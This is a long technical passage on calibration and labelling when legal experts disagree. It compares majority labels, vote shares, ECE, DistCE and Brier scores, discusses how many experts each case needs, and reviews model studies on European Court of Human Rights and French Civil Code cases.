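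Whether to average also depends on why the members are unsure. If all five members of the hesitant panel say 60% on the basis of the same evidence, 60% is a sensible summary. But if each had a different, independent reason to lean towards "unlawful", and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, their odds of 1.5 to 1 would multiply to 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88%. Members of a legal panel mostly see the same file, so the average is usually safer, but the tester should read their reasons before relying on it.

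People are also often bad at giving numerical probabilities. For example, the American lawyers who forecast the results of their own cases were overconfident. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, therefore asked people to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each possible label. They counted "unsure" either as a full vote or as half a vote. If a lawyer answered "yes" to "unlawful" and "unsure" to "lawful", the probability of "unlawful" would be 50% if "unsure" counted as a full vote and 67% if it counted as half. The tester therefore has to decide how much weight to give "unsure".

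Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Waste a Single Annotation*, keep raters' stated confidence but reduce it for those who claim to be very confident and often disagree with colleagues. They admit that this method fails when poor raters agree with one another. It would also penalise lawyer C in the insider-trading example, who was confident and correct but usually outvoted on the disputed trades.

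### One label or the whole split

A single label suits the way law works, because a court has to convict or acquit and a bank has to report a payment or not. Courts also value finality, because people have to plan their lives around a decision even if reasonable lawyers still disagree with it. If the label is meant to stand in for a court's decision, it seems natural for it to be equally definite.

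A decision needs a threshold as well as a probability, and different users need different thresholds. A compliance officer may have to report conduct that is 20% likely to be unlawful, while a prosecutor may want to be 90% sure before bringing charges. A majority label imposes a threshold of one half on both. Finality is also a weak reason for a hired panel to use majority vote, since the panel has no authority to end a dispute.

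Even when the law requires a single answer, that answer need not be the majority's. Dworkin discussed the principle that a vague statute applies only to conduct its words indisputably cover. Under that principle, a serious split among competent lawyers might itself be a reason to label the conduct lawful. A tester who automatically follows the majority unknowingly takes a position on whether such a split should affect the label.

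Singh and colleagues make the strongest claim for keeping the split, arguing that when raters legitimately disagree, the distribution of their answers is the ground truth and not a noisy estimate of it. This is plausible for judging whether a request sounds polite, which was one of their tasks, but less convincing for judging whether a payment came from a stolen card, which has a true answer however the experts vote. Even on a question of law, a three-to-two split may only mean that two panel members missed an amendment to the statute.

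Wu and colleagues also favour soft labels but assume that each case has one true answer, so someone can keep the vote split without accepting Singh and colleagues' view of what it means. Testers probably have a good enough practical reason to keep it, because they can work out the majority label from the votes but can't recover the votes from the label.

### Which method suits which meaning of "unlawful"

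If "unlawful" means that a court would find the conduct unlawful, the most suitable label is the average probability that panel members give to such a ruling. Some of the cases may later reach court, or the tester can add already decided cases that the members don't recognise. The tester can then weight members by how well they forecast the rulings, which is a better test than how often they agree with each other.

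If the label "unlawful" means the correct legal answer, as Dworkin understood it, a majority vote is reasonable when the members are competent and have different blind spots. Discussion is also easiest to justify on this reading, because a lone dissenter may have the better argument. A senior expert who breaks ties should therefore consider the members' reasons as well as their votes. A tester should not use the Dawid and Skene model on cases where many members answer "the law leaves this open", because the model would still assign those cases a hidden true label.

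If the label means that most qualified experts, or a certain share of them, would call the conduct unlawful, it should be the panel's vote share. The panel members should be a random sample of those experts, and they should vote privately, with each vote counting equally. Discussion, weighting and tie-breaks would distort the result, as they would in an opinion poll.

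## What calibration means when the experts disagree

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out to be true. This is easy to check when the results are known, as with decided lawsuits. But if a panel splits seven to three, the tester has to decide what would count as a match.

### Expected calibration error

The most widely used measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts a model's predictions into groups of similar confidence, called bins, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of predictions that were correct. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, gives the formula:

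ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here n is the number of predictions, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, acc is the share that were correct and conf is the average confidence. Confidence means the probability of whichever answer the model favours, so a model that gives a payment a 10% chance of being unlawful has 90% confidence in "lawful". Suppose a model judges 100 cases:

| Average confidence | Cases | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
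|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 40 | 22 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 40 | 28 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.07.

A low ECE doesn't make a model useful. As Pavlovic points out, a model that always predicts the most common answer, with that answer's overall frequency as its confidence, has an ECE of zero. If 2% of payments are fraudulent, a model that gives every payment a 2% chance of fraud is perfectly calibrated but never finds any. ECE also depends on how the tester chooses the bins, because errors in opposite directions can cancel within a wide bin.

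These problems arise even when every case has a known answer. Applying the formula also requires deciding which predictions were correct, and when the panel is divided, the majority's answer is usually treated as correct.

### Why the majority label penalises a faithful model

Suppose ten lawyers judge each of ten cases, and in every case seven say "unlawful". A model gives each case a 0.7 probability of being unlawful, which matches the panel's vote share. If the majority vote is treated as the correct label, all ten cases are unlawful, so the model has 100% accuracy but 70% confidence, and its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.3. A second model that gives every case a probability of 1.0 has an ECE of zero. The ranking reverses if the models are scored against the vote shares, because the first model then has no error and the second is off by 0.3 in every case.

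*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) argues from this kind of example that ECE against majority labels is the wrong test when people inherently disagree. It starts from the requirement, which seems hard to reject, that a model that reports exactly how people's judgments divide should count as perfectly calibrated. Scoring against majority labels violates this requirement, and such a model can then improve its score only by reporting more certainty than the people have.

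Baan and colleagues tested the argument on pairs of English sentences. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether the second sentence was definitely true given the first, definitely false, or neither. Baan and colleagues compared RoBERTa, a language model trained for the task, with an "oracle" that returned the actual vote shares.

| | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, rescaled | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
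| ECE against the majority (lower is better) | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Average distance from the vote shares (lower is better) | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

The oracle had the worst ECE of the three although it knew every vote. Its accuracy was 100%, so an ECE of 0.25 means the average majority was about 75%. The questions were fairly divisive because the dataset's creators had deliberately picked pairs on which at most three of five earlier annotators agreed. The oracle's ECE would be much lower on a panel's routine cases.

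The middle column shows the effect of optimising the wrong score, ECE. Baan and colleagues used temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities, making all its answers more or less confident at once. They chose the number that gave the lowest ECE. The rescaled model looks almost perfectly calibrated by that score, but its probabilities are still 22 percentage points from the vote shares on average. Rescaling removed some of the worst errors, but also some of the predictions that had been nearly exact.

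Rescaling a model's confidence against majority labels can worsen its calibration against the annotators' own answers. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a small artificial dataset that includes a group of points on which annotators split 70 to 30. Temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error (ECE) against majority labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the error against the annotators' own answers from 6.26% to 9.64%.

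Tao and colleagues get this second figure by scoring each prediction against the answer of one randomly chosen annotator, instead of the majority label, and averaging over many such draws. In the example with ten cases, a randomly chosen lawyer says "unlawful" 70% of the time, so the model that predicts 0.7 has an ECE of zero. The title of Baan and colleagues' paper goes a little too far, because ECE can still measure calibration when experts disagree if the tester replaces the majority label with a random expert's answer.

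Majority scoring is appropriate when "70%" means a 70% chance that most of the panel will say "unlawful". A model that can foresee a seven-to-three vote for "unlawful" should then say 100%. If it says 70%, it matches the share of lawyers who hold that view but understates the chance that they will be the majority, and the ECE of 0.3 correctly measures that error.

### Distance from the panel, case by case

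Baan and colleagues propose to compare the model with the human answers separately for each case. Their main measure is the distribution calibration error, or DistCE:

DistCE(x) = ½ × Σ_c |f_c(x) − v_c(x)|

Here f_c(x) is the model's probability for answer c in case x, and v_c(x) is the share of people who gave that answer. With only two answers, the formula reduces to the difference between the model's probability of "unlawful" and the share of people who answered "unlawful". If a model assigns "unlawful" a probability of 0.9 and seven of ten lawyers answer "unlawful", its DistCE is 0.2.

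They add two other measures, which are less helpful for a yes-or-no question. EntCE compares the entropy of the model's probabilities with the entropy of the people's votes. A model that assigns a probability of 0.3 to an answer with a vote share of 0.7 gets a perfect score, because the entropies are equal even though the model and the people favor opposite answers. RankCS counts how often the model ranks the answers in the same order as the people do, which with two answers is just accuracy against the majority.

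DistCE is stricter than any test on groups of cases. Suppose a model gives each of ten cases a score of 0.7. In five of them all the lawyers say "unlawful", and in the other five only 40% do. The average vote share is 0.7, so the model passes Tao and colleagues' test against a random lawyer. But it is off by 0.3 in every case, and the average doesn't help someone deciding what to do about one of them.

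Detecting this failure takes at least two opinions per case. If 70% of lawyers said "unlawful" in each case, two randomly chosen lawyers would agree 58% of the time, but in the mixed set they would agree 76% of the time. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) turns this idea into a series of tests, in which more independent opinions on each case allow the tester to check a finer kind of calibration. Mimori, Sasada and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration*, similarly score a model on its estimate of how often two medical experts will disagree about an image.

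To find out what a good DistCE looks like, Baan and colleagues took 20 of the 100 votes on each pair and treated their vote shares as a model's predictions. These shares came much closer to the full vote than RoBERTa's predictions did. The comparison slightly favors the 20 votes because they were part of the 100, but the gap was far too large for the overlap to explain.

### The trouble with three lawyers

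A legal panel rarely has 100 members, or even 20. With a small panel, DistCE can reward the overconfidence it was meant to expose.

Suppose 90% of qualified lawyers would call some conduct unlawful, and the tester picks three lawyers at random from the whole profession. One model outputs a probability of 0.9, which exactly matches the 90% share, and another outputs 1.0.

| Votes for "unlawful" | Vote share | Probability | Distance from 0.9 | Distance from 1.0 |
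|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.729 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.243 | 0.233 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.027 | 0.567 | 0.667 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.900 | 1.000 |
| Average | 0.90 | | 0.146 | 0.100 |

The overconfident model scores better, with an expected absolute distance of 0.100 against 0.146. Predicting 1.0 instead of 0.9 is 0.1 closer to the panel's vote share when the panel is unanimous, which happens 72.9% of the time, and 0.1 further away otherwise. In general, the prediction with the lowest expected absolute distance is the median of the possible vote shares, weighted by their probability. Here the median is 1.0 because the panel is unanimous more than half the time.

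For a panel of three, the median is 1.0 whenever more than about 79% of the profession would say "unlawful". A model could therefore lower its DistCE by rounding its estimate up to 1.0 in every such case. In the example with 90%, the honest model scores better than the overconfident one only when the panel has at least seven members.

Baan and colleagues say that one advantage of DistCE is that it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters can't expect to improve their score by reporting anything other than the true probability. This is correct if the tester knows the true share, but not if the tester has only a small sample of votes. Their own experiment had 100 votes per item, so the difference hardly affected it.

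The Brier score avoids the problem by squaring the difference. In its original use, it averages the squared gap between a stated probability and an outcome of 0 or 1, and a tester can put the vote share in place of the outcome:

Brier score = average of (p − v)²

Under squared error, the model in the example that predicts 0.9 has an expected score of 0.03, and the one that predicts 1.0 has 0.04. Squaring penalizes large misses much more than small ones, so the occasional split panel outweighs the frequent unanimous ones, and the best prediction is the mean of the possible vote shares. That mean equals the profession's true share for a panel of any size. Absolute error is still common. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) ranks it second in popularity in academic work, after squared error.

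The honest model's 0.03 is entirely the result of chance in who sat on the panel, so the Brier score ranks the two models correctly but makes both look worse than they are. Mimori and colleagues derive a correction. For a yes-or-no question and a panel of n members, it is:

corrected score = (p − v)² − v(1 − v) / (n − 1)

Averaged over many panels, this gives 0 for the honest model and 0.01 for the overconfident one, which is the square of its true error of 0.1. The formula needs at least two opinions per case, because a single vote contains no information about disagreement. It can give a negative number for a single case, so it is useful only as an average over many.

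Logarithmic scores, which are also proper, penalize false certainty much more heavily. Pavlovic and colleagues prefer one of them, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for tasks on which people disagree. It would give the model that outputs 1.0 an infinite penalty the first time one lawyer dissented. This is a good reason to stop a model from ever outputting 1.0, but a tester with a small panel may not want one eccentric vote to decide the whole comparison.

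### How many experts each case needs

AI evaluations commonly collect one to five ratings per item, which several recent studies find is too few. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated comparisons between a perfect model and a slightly worse one, and found that even five to ten ratings per item were not enough for many common measures. For a fixed budget, rating fewer items up to 100 times each could give more reliable results than rating many items a few times.

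Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, add that the best design depends on the measure. If the tester only wants to know whether a model matches the majority, adding items usually helps more than adding raters. If the tester wants to know whether the model matches the range of opinion, each item needs more raters, often more than ten. About 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if the tester divides them well between items and raters.

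Each rater usually judges many items, which raises the number of ratings needed. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) found that keeping track of which raters had judged which batch of comments increased the number of ratings needed for a reliable comparison of accuracy from 500 to 2,500. One strict rater affects a whole batch, so 20 answers from that rater provide less information than answers from 20 people. On two other datasets, the smallest sets of ratings that reliably separated the models on measures of the spread of opinion had 40 to 100 raters per item.

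Legal panels are far smaller than these standards require, and 1,000 ratings would take about 330 hours at the 20 minutes per document that the *AIReg-Bench* experts spent. But legal panels may not need to be as large, because the simulations used crowdworkers' ratings of toxic comments and chatbot conversations, and a panel can be smaller when its members agree more. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), where people rated photographs for how safe they looked, the reliability of a single rating was only 0.138, so even a perfect model could have reached a correlation of only 0.37 with one person's ratings, 0.78 with the average of ten people's and 0.87 with the average of twenty people's. The same formula gives a limit of about 0.57 for the average of three people's ratings. If *AIReg-Bench*'s alpha of 0.651 is a fair estimate of one expert's reliability,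 the limit for a panel of three experts is about 0.92.

Experts in the same profession don't necessarily agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three experts rated AI responses. On how well the responses handled boundaries and disclaimers, a single expert's reliability was 0.087, and averaging all three raised it only to 0.223. The experts disagreed systematically because they worked from different clinical frameworks. Adding experts would give a better estimate of how common each framework is, but averaging ratings across two frameworks may produce a view that nobody holds.

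For some purposes, one expert per case is enough. Tao and colleagues rescaled a model's confidence on small photographs that about 51 people had each labelled. When they used one randomly drawn label for each of 5,000 photographs, the expected calibration error against random annotators was 1.53%. Using all the labels gave 1.51%, and using the majority label gave 4.29%. A tester who wants to know only whether a system is overconfident on average could therefore send each case to a single lawyer. That lawyer has to be chosen at random for each case, or the system will end up calibrated to one person. Estimating the vote share in a particular case, however, might take dozens of lawyers for that case alone.

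### Three tests of "90% likely to be unlawful"

More votes improve the estimate of what lawyers think. Whether that is the right target depends on which of three things the system's 90% means, and each needs different data.

If the system's probability is a forecast of how a court would rule, the tester needs rulings to check it. Among decided cases that the system had rated at about 90%, courts should have found the conduct unlawful in about nine out of ten. With 100 such rulings, the estimate of that share would be accurate to within about six percentage points, but it would apply only to the kinds of cases that reach court. Lawyers' predictions of the rulings are a weak substitute, because American lawyers were overconfident about their own cases.

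If a system's stated confidence means confidence in the correct legal answer, the tester needs cases whose answers are beyond serious dispute, such as questions that a binding ruling settled after the system's training ended. If the system is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers it rated at 90% will be right. No such data exist for questions that the law leaves open, and a good record on settled questions is only indirect evidence of calibration on open ones.

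If a model's probability describes expert opinion, testing it requires private votes from randomly chosen lawyers, with enough votes on each case for the particular test. Xu and colleagues score models separately against the outcomes of cases at the European Court of Human Rights and against its judges' votes.

A system can be calibrated to expert opinion but not to court decisions, even if no lawyer or judge makes a mistake. Suppose 70% of lawyers would call each of a set of cases unlawful, and the system gives each case a probability of 0.7, which matches expert opinion perfectly. The cases then go to a court of seven judges, drawn from the same profession, who vote without discussion. At least four of the seven will vote "unlawful" 87% of the time. The system's 0.7 is 17 points too low as a forecast of the court's decisions, because a majority of the court is more likely to side with the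 prevailing opinion than a single judge is.

Systematic differences between courts and lawyers can have the opposite effect, making a system's error against the panel smaller than its error against the courts. If nine in ten lawyers think a statute covers a type of conduct but juries often acquit out of sympathy, courts might convict in only 60% of the cases. A system that assigns a probability of 0.9 would then have no error against the lawyers and an error of 0.3 against the courts. Adding lawyers to the panel would not reduce the error against the courts.

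### Copying the experts' mistakes

One objection to Baan and colleagues is that a model that learns to match experts' disagreement may also learn their errors. On the 20 trades discussed earlier, only one of the three lawyers had read the latest ruling, so the share of votes for "unlawful" was 0.33 even though every trade was unlawful. A model that assigns each of these trades a 0.33 probability of being unlawful has a DistCE of zero, but its estimate is 67 percentage points too low.

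Hanada and Futami (2026) show in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* how this can happen on a larger scale. They took datasets with known answers, including one on mortgages, and simulated annotators who sometimes gave the wrong label. On the mortgage data, one set of models had an average ECE of 0.064 against the true answers before any adjustment, and 0.114 after being adjusted to match the annotators' average. In another test, which used people's labels of photographs, the same kind of adjustment moved the models closer to the people's labels and further from the original ones.

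Their remedy is to estimate the annotators' error rates and undo their effect. Suppose lawyers call lawful conduct unlawful 10% of the time and recognise unlawful conduct 80% of the time. Among cases that are truly unlawful 90% of the time, the expected share of "unlawful" votes is:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

A tester who compared a system's 0.9 with this 0.73 would wrongly conclude that the system was overconfident. Subtracting the false-alarm rate and dividing by the difference between the two rates recovers the right figure:

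(0.73 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.9

Adjusting the models to labels corrected in this way lowered the ECE on the mortgage data to 0.008. But the correction assumes that every case has a true answer and that annotators are equally likely to err whatever a case's score. When the error rates have to be estimated, it also assumes that annotators err independently. The independence assumption fails if lawyers rely on the same outdated textbook, and the assumption of equal error rates across scores probably fails for borderline cases.

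Tao and colleagues assume the opposite, that disagreement is inherent to the task and should not be corrected. We can't tell from the votes alone which assumption is right, since a lawyer who has missed a ruling and one who interprets it differently may cast the same vote. Baan and colleagues acknowledge that separating real disagreement from noise is an important challenge, and that treating all annotators as one population is a simplification.

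Having other people relabel the same items can show how much a label depended on who supplied it. When Pavlovic and colleagues had people relabel two sets of handwritten-style digits, the leading label changed for about 3% of the images in a standard set and about 33% in a set whose labels a model had generated. Someone testing a model on legal questions could do better than relabelling by asking the members of a split panel for their reasons. If the minority cites a decision that the others then accept as binding, the original vote share was partly the result of a mistake, and a model shouldn't learn to match it.

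None of this is an objection to a system whose stated purpose is to report what lawyers think. If most lawyers are wrong about a new ruling, an accurate report of their opinion includes the error. But a user may mistake that report for a statement about the law.

### Acting only above a threshold

Many organisations turn a probability into an action with a fixed threshold. A bank might freeze an account only if its system rates the conduct at least 90% likely to be unlawful. The same number selects different accounts depending on what the rating means, as some invented figures show:

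| Case | Share of lawyers who say "unlawful" | Chance that a court would convict | Freeze at 0.9 on vote share? | Freeze at 0.9 on conviction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The law and the likely verdict are both clear | 0.98 | 0.97 | Yes | Yes |
| The statute applies, but juries often acquit | 0.95 | 0.60 | Yes | No |
| A new ruling binds the courts, but many lawyers have not read it | 0.55 | 0.95 | No | Yes |
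| Lawyers lean one way, and seven judges would vote | 0.75 | 0.93 | No | Yes |

For the court of seven in the last row, a 0.9 chance of conviction corresponds to a vote share of about 0.72. A 0.9 threshold on vote share means that no more than one lawyer in ten would object to any particular freeze, but it doesn't limit how many freezes a court would find unjustified. A calibrated forecast with the same threshold limits unjustified freezes to about one in ten on average, though lawyers may be divided over some of the freezes it allows.

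A threshold on confidence in the correct legal answer can select yet another set of cases. The seven-to-three vote on the chat-group trader fails a 0.9 threshold on vote share. But if the lawyers judged independently, it passes a 0.9 threshold on confidence, because the majority's answer then has about a 97% probability of being correct. The bank needs a separate rule for questions that the law leaves open.

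Small panels make the 0.9 threshold even less precise. With three lawyers, only a unanimous vote reaches it. If 80% of the profession would call the conduct unlawful, three randomly chosen lawyers will all call it unlawful 51% of the time, so about half of these cases would pass a threshold they should fail. If 90% would, all three will agree that it is unlawful only 73% of the time, so more than a quarter of the cases that should just pass will fail.

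A system can have a low overall ECE and still be poorly calibrated on the cases above the bank's threshold. Suppose it gives 950 payments a 0.1 probability of being unlawful and 50 payments a probability of 0.9. The first rating is accurate, since 95 of the 950 are unlawful, but only 30 of the 50 payments in the second group are. The system's confidence in the more likely verdict, lawful or unlawful, is 0.9 in every case and its accuracy is 0.885, so its ECE is only 0.015. Yet 20 of the 50 accounts it freezes belong to customers who did nothing unlawful. The bank should therefore test calibration separately on the cases above its threshold.

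The bank could also let the system decline to answer. *CROWD-CALIBRATOR* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) estimates how people would divide on a text and has the model abstain when its probabilities are far from that estimate. The division has to be estimated because most datasets have only three to five labels per text, too few to learn the range of opinion directly. The method performed about as well as existing abstention methods on hate speech, and better on sentence pairs like those in Baan and colleagues' experiment. A bank that used it would send a payment to a human reviewer when the system was confident but lawyers would probably split. It would not catch payments on which the lawyers agree with each other but a court would disagree with them.

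## Tests of language models against expert panels

Divided expert votes can be used to train a model as well as to test it. Researchers have tried both with legal material, mostly on models that have since been replaced. The scores are therefore weak evidence of what current models can do, but they still show how results can change with the choice of labels and measures.

### Split votes in Strasbourg

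Xu and colleagues ran what they believe was the first systematic test of whether a legal model's probabilities match human judgments. They used LegalBERT, a 2020 language model that is tiny by current standards. The model took the facts of a case at the European Court of Human Rights and the Convention articles the applicant relied on as input, then estimated how likely the Court was to find each article violated. They trained it on older cases and tested it on cases from 2017 to 2019. They left out large language models, partly because researchers had not yet agreed on how to measure their calibration.

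The test set contained 1,575 pairs of a case and an article. The judges were unanimous on 1,463 and split on 112. Accuracy in the table is an F1 score, which combines the share of predicted violations that were real with the share of real violations that the model found. All figures range from 0 to 100.

| | Original model | After temperature scaling | Trained on vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, unanimous votes | 69.3 | 69.3 | 67.3 |
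| F1, split votes | 53.7 | 53.7 | 46.2 |
| ECE, all votes | 23.8 | 3.0 | 22.3 |
| DistCE, all votes | 26.2 | 36.6 | 25.8 |
| DistCE, unanimous votes | 25.1 | 37.2 | 24.7 |
| DistCE, split votes | 41.0 | 28.3 | 40.7 |

The model did much worse when the judges split. Some of that drop was unavoidable, because a slightly different bench might have decided a four-to-three case the other way, and no model can reliably predict such a result from the facts. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because the test set had only about 11 split pairs for each of the ten articles and the score on them varied by several points between training runs.

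Xu and colleagues also measured how much the facts helped by comparing the probability that the model gave to the right answer with the probability from a second model that was not given the facts. Having the facts typically multiplied that probability by about 1.7 on unanimous votes and by about 0.9 on split votes, so on split votes the model would have done slightly better without them. Although the model did worse on split votes as a group, it did no worse on closely divided votes than on those with a single dissenter.

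### Why better calibration moved the model away from the judges

Temperature scaling divided the model's raw scores by 5.5, which lowers a 99% probability to about 70%. The model still favoured the same answers, so its F1 score didn't change. Its expected calibration error fell almost to zero, but its average distance from the judges' votes (DistCE) rose by about ten points.

This looks like a trade-off between predicting outcomes and matching the judges, but much of it may come from how DistCE measures distance. Suppose a model picks the right answer in 75% of unanimous cases. If it always claims to be certain, its distance from the vote is 0 when it is right and 100 when it is wrong, for an average of 25. If it honestly says 75%, the average is:

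0.75 × 25 + 0.25 × 75 = 37.5

These two figures nearly match those Xu and colleagues found on unanimous votes before and after scaling. The honest model scores worse because DistCE uses absolute distance, which also rewards overconfidence when a panel has only three members. With squared distance, the honest model would have the lower error, 0.19 against 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Scaling brought the model closer to the judges on split votes because it pushed all answers towards 50%, which is nearer to a divided vote. Xu and colleagues rightly don't count this as an improvement. If the split votes in the test set followed the Chamber's usual pattern, a model that always answered 50% would have had a DistCE of between 24 and 30 on them, a range that includes the scaled model's 28.3.

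After scaling, 70% meant that the model would be right roughly seven times in ten. It did not mean that about five of seven judges would find a violation, because the judges might all agree on a case that the model could not reliably predict.

To teach the model about the judges' doubt, Xu and colleagues replaced each verdict in the training data with the share of judges who voted for it, so a six-to-one vote became 0.86 instead of 1. DistCE fell by only 0.4 points, well within the variation between training runs. A likely reason is that the labels barely changed. Only 960 of the 14,513 training pairs had a split vote, and most Chamber splits had one dissenter, so the average label moved by less than two percentage points. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against training on vote shares in general, since a panel that split in a third of its cases would give a model much more to learn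 from.

### Nine ways to label the same cases

Steging and Zbiegień asked how the choice of label affects a model. They took the Grand Chamber's decisions in fair-trial cases as ground truth and treated every Chamber decision as uncertain, since the Grand Chamber might have decided the case differently. They compared nine ways of handling the Chamber cases during training. For each method, they trained seven models on different samples of pre-2015 cases and tested them on later cases.

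The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients multiplied by 100. A perfect model scores 100, one that guesses scores about 0, and one that does worse than guessing scores below 0.

| Treatment of Chamber cases in training | Score on 34 Grand Chamber cases | Standard deviation across the seven models | Score on 871 Chamber cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the Chamber's verdict | −4.7 | 6.1 | 14.4 |
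| Leave them out | 18.7 | 20.0 | 0.1 |
| Leave them out, but give more weight to Grand Chamber cases that resemble them | 23.1 | 17.4 | 1.2 |
| Copy the verdict of the most similar Grand Chamber case | 5.5 | 11.0 | 9.1 |
| Use each judge's vote as a separate label | −5.9 | 14.7 | 16.2 |
| Average the votes | 1.9 | 17.3 | 14.5 |
| "Violation" if any judge voted for one | 1.4 | 19.2 | 11.6 |
| "No violation" if any judge voted against one | 3.9 | 16.6 | 14.4 |
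| Keep only unanimous cases | 1.3 | 13.4 | 15.2 |

Leaving out the Chamber cases seems to work best on the Grand Chamber cases, but there are only 34 test cases. With so few, a model that guesses can score anywhere from about −34 to 34 by luck, and all nine averages are inside that range. The best and worst methods differ by only about five correct answers. Averaging over seven models doesn't remove this problem because all seven were tested on the same 34 cases. Most Grand Chamber cases were also too long for the models to process in full, so the researchers cut out the middle of the longer ones.

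On the 871 Chamber cases, which allow a firmer conclusion, luck can shift a score by about 7 points in either direction. Seven of the nine methods scored between 9 and 16. The two that left Chamber cases out of training did no better than guessing, perhaps because the Grand Chamber decides cases in its own way or because each model had only 116 Grand Chamber cases to learn from. The differences among the methods that turn judges' votes into labels are too small to show which is best. Steging and Zbiegień do not pick one, and they think all nine rest on assumptions that nobody can verify.

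The experiment does show that a single prediction can change greatly with the choice of training data and labels. In one Chamber case, the average predicted probability of a violation was 0.93 when the training labels counted any vote for a violation, and 0.02 when the training data kept only unanimous cases. In a second case, the average prediction differed by the same amount between training only on unanimous cases and training without Chamber cases but with more weight on the Grand Chamber cases that resemble them. One of the two cases had a single dissent, and Steging and Zbiegień found no clear reason in either case for the predictions to differ so much. They chose these cases as illustrations, so the typical gap may be much smaller.

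Part of the movement is mechanical, because the researchers began with equal numbers of violations and non-violations. The rule that counts any vote for a violation could therefore only add violations, and models trained on those labels generally gave high probabilities. Even so, whether a user who acted on every case with a probability above 0.9 would act on the first case depends on a labelling rule that the user might never hear about.

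### Errors where the annotators disagree

The French study of uncited legal articles, *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, examined which passages a model got wrong. Two annotators judged whether the court was applying a given article of the Civil Code in each of 1,015 passages. They disagreed on 339, which a third annotator settled. The main model combined four language models. Its false positives were the passages it marked as applying the article although the final label was "no".

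| Final label "no" | Passages | False positives | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both annotators had said "no" | 251 | 21 | 8.4% |
| The annotators had disagreed | 314 | 45 | 14.3% |

False positives were 1.7 times as frequent where the annotators disagreed. The same pattern appeared in all nine of the simpler models the researchers tested, and was statistically significant in seven. The researchers stress that two thirds of the false positives fell on disputed passages, but that figure overstates the effect, because more than half of all the "no" passages were disputed.

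The result may mean that models and lawyers struggle with the same hard cases, but the final labels suggest another explanation as well. The third annotator answered "no" to 92.6% of the disputes. On every disputed passage, one of the first two annotators had answered "yes", so the model agreed with a legally trained person in each of those 45 false positives. A third annotator more willing to answer "yes" would have turned some of them into correct answers.

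The calibration results have the same weakness. The model's calibration error was 0.30 on disputed passages and 0.15 on the rest, and the study concludes that the model stayed confident while being wrong. Its average probability of "yes" on the disputed passages, calculated from the published breakdown, was about 0.37. Only 7% of the final labels were "yes", so the model looks far too confident when measured against them. But when each of the three annotators' answers is counted as a vote, the average share of "yes" votes was 0.36. The two averages are close, although the model's answers on individual passages ranged from below 0.2 to above 0.8 and often differed widely from the share of "yes" votes.

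Some errors did not involve disputed law. In one passage, a commercial lease copied the wording of the Code's article on major repairs. Both annotators saw that the court was interpreting the lease, not applying the article, but the model gave a probability of 0.80. Its mistake was to match words, and adding more lawyers to the panel would not change the label. A larger panel might change the label in a disputed passage about a loan, where the model gave a probability of 0.87. The court had used a phrase from the Code's rules on written proof, and the annotators disagreed about whether those rules or the separate ones for consumer credit governed.

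The researchers also asked ten general language models the same question without training them on the labels. These models answered "yes" to between 22% and 96% of the passages, when the true share was 44%, and all performed much worse than the combined model. They were open models that predate the strongest current ones. The dataset also put them at a disadvantage because it contained only passages that OpenAI's o3 model had accepted. All the "no" passages were therefore o3's mistakes, which models that reason like o3 would tend to repeat.

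### Agreeing with the median expert

Large language models did much better on *AIReg-Bench*, the test of compliance with the EU's AI Act. Ten models scored the same 120 extracts as the legal experts, also from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared each model's score with the median of the three experts' scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, reached a weighted kappa of 0.863. It matched the median exactly on 60% of the extracts and was within one point on all but seven. GPT-5 reached 0.849, and o3 mini, the weakest model, reached 0.624.

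The experts' agreement with one another, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.651. Gemini's higher weighted kappa does not show that it agreed with the experts better than they agreed with one another, because the two measures make different comparisons. Alpha compares individual experts, while the weighted kappa compares the model with the median of three experts' scores, which removes much of their individual error. On the most disputed extract, the experts gave 1, 5 and 5, so the median was 5. A model that answered 5 would match the panel's score exactly, even though two of the three pairs of experts were four points apart.

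A rough calculation shows how much difference this makes. It assumes that each extract has a true score, that the experts' errors are independent, and that alpha equals the correlation between two experts. It also uses a panel's average in place of its median.

| Comparison | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| One expert with another expert | 0.65 |
| One expert with the average of three others | 0.74 |
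| A perfect model with one expert | 0.81 |
| A perfect model with the average of three experts | 0.92 |

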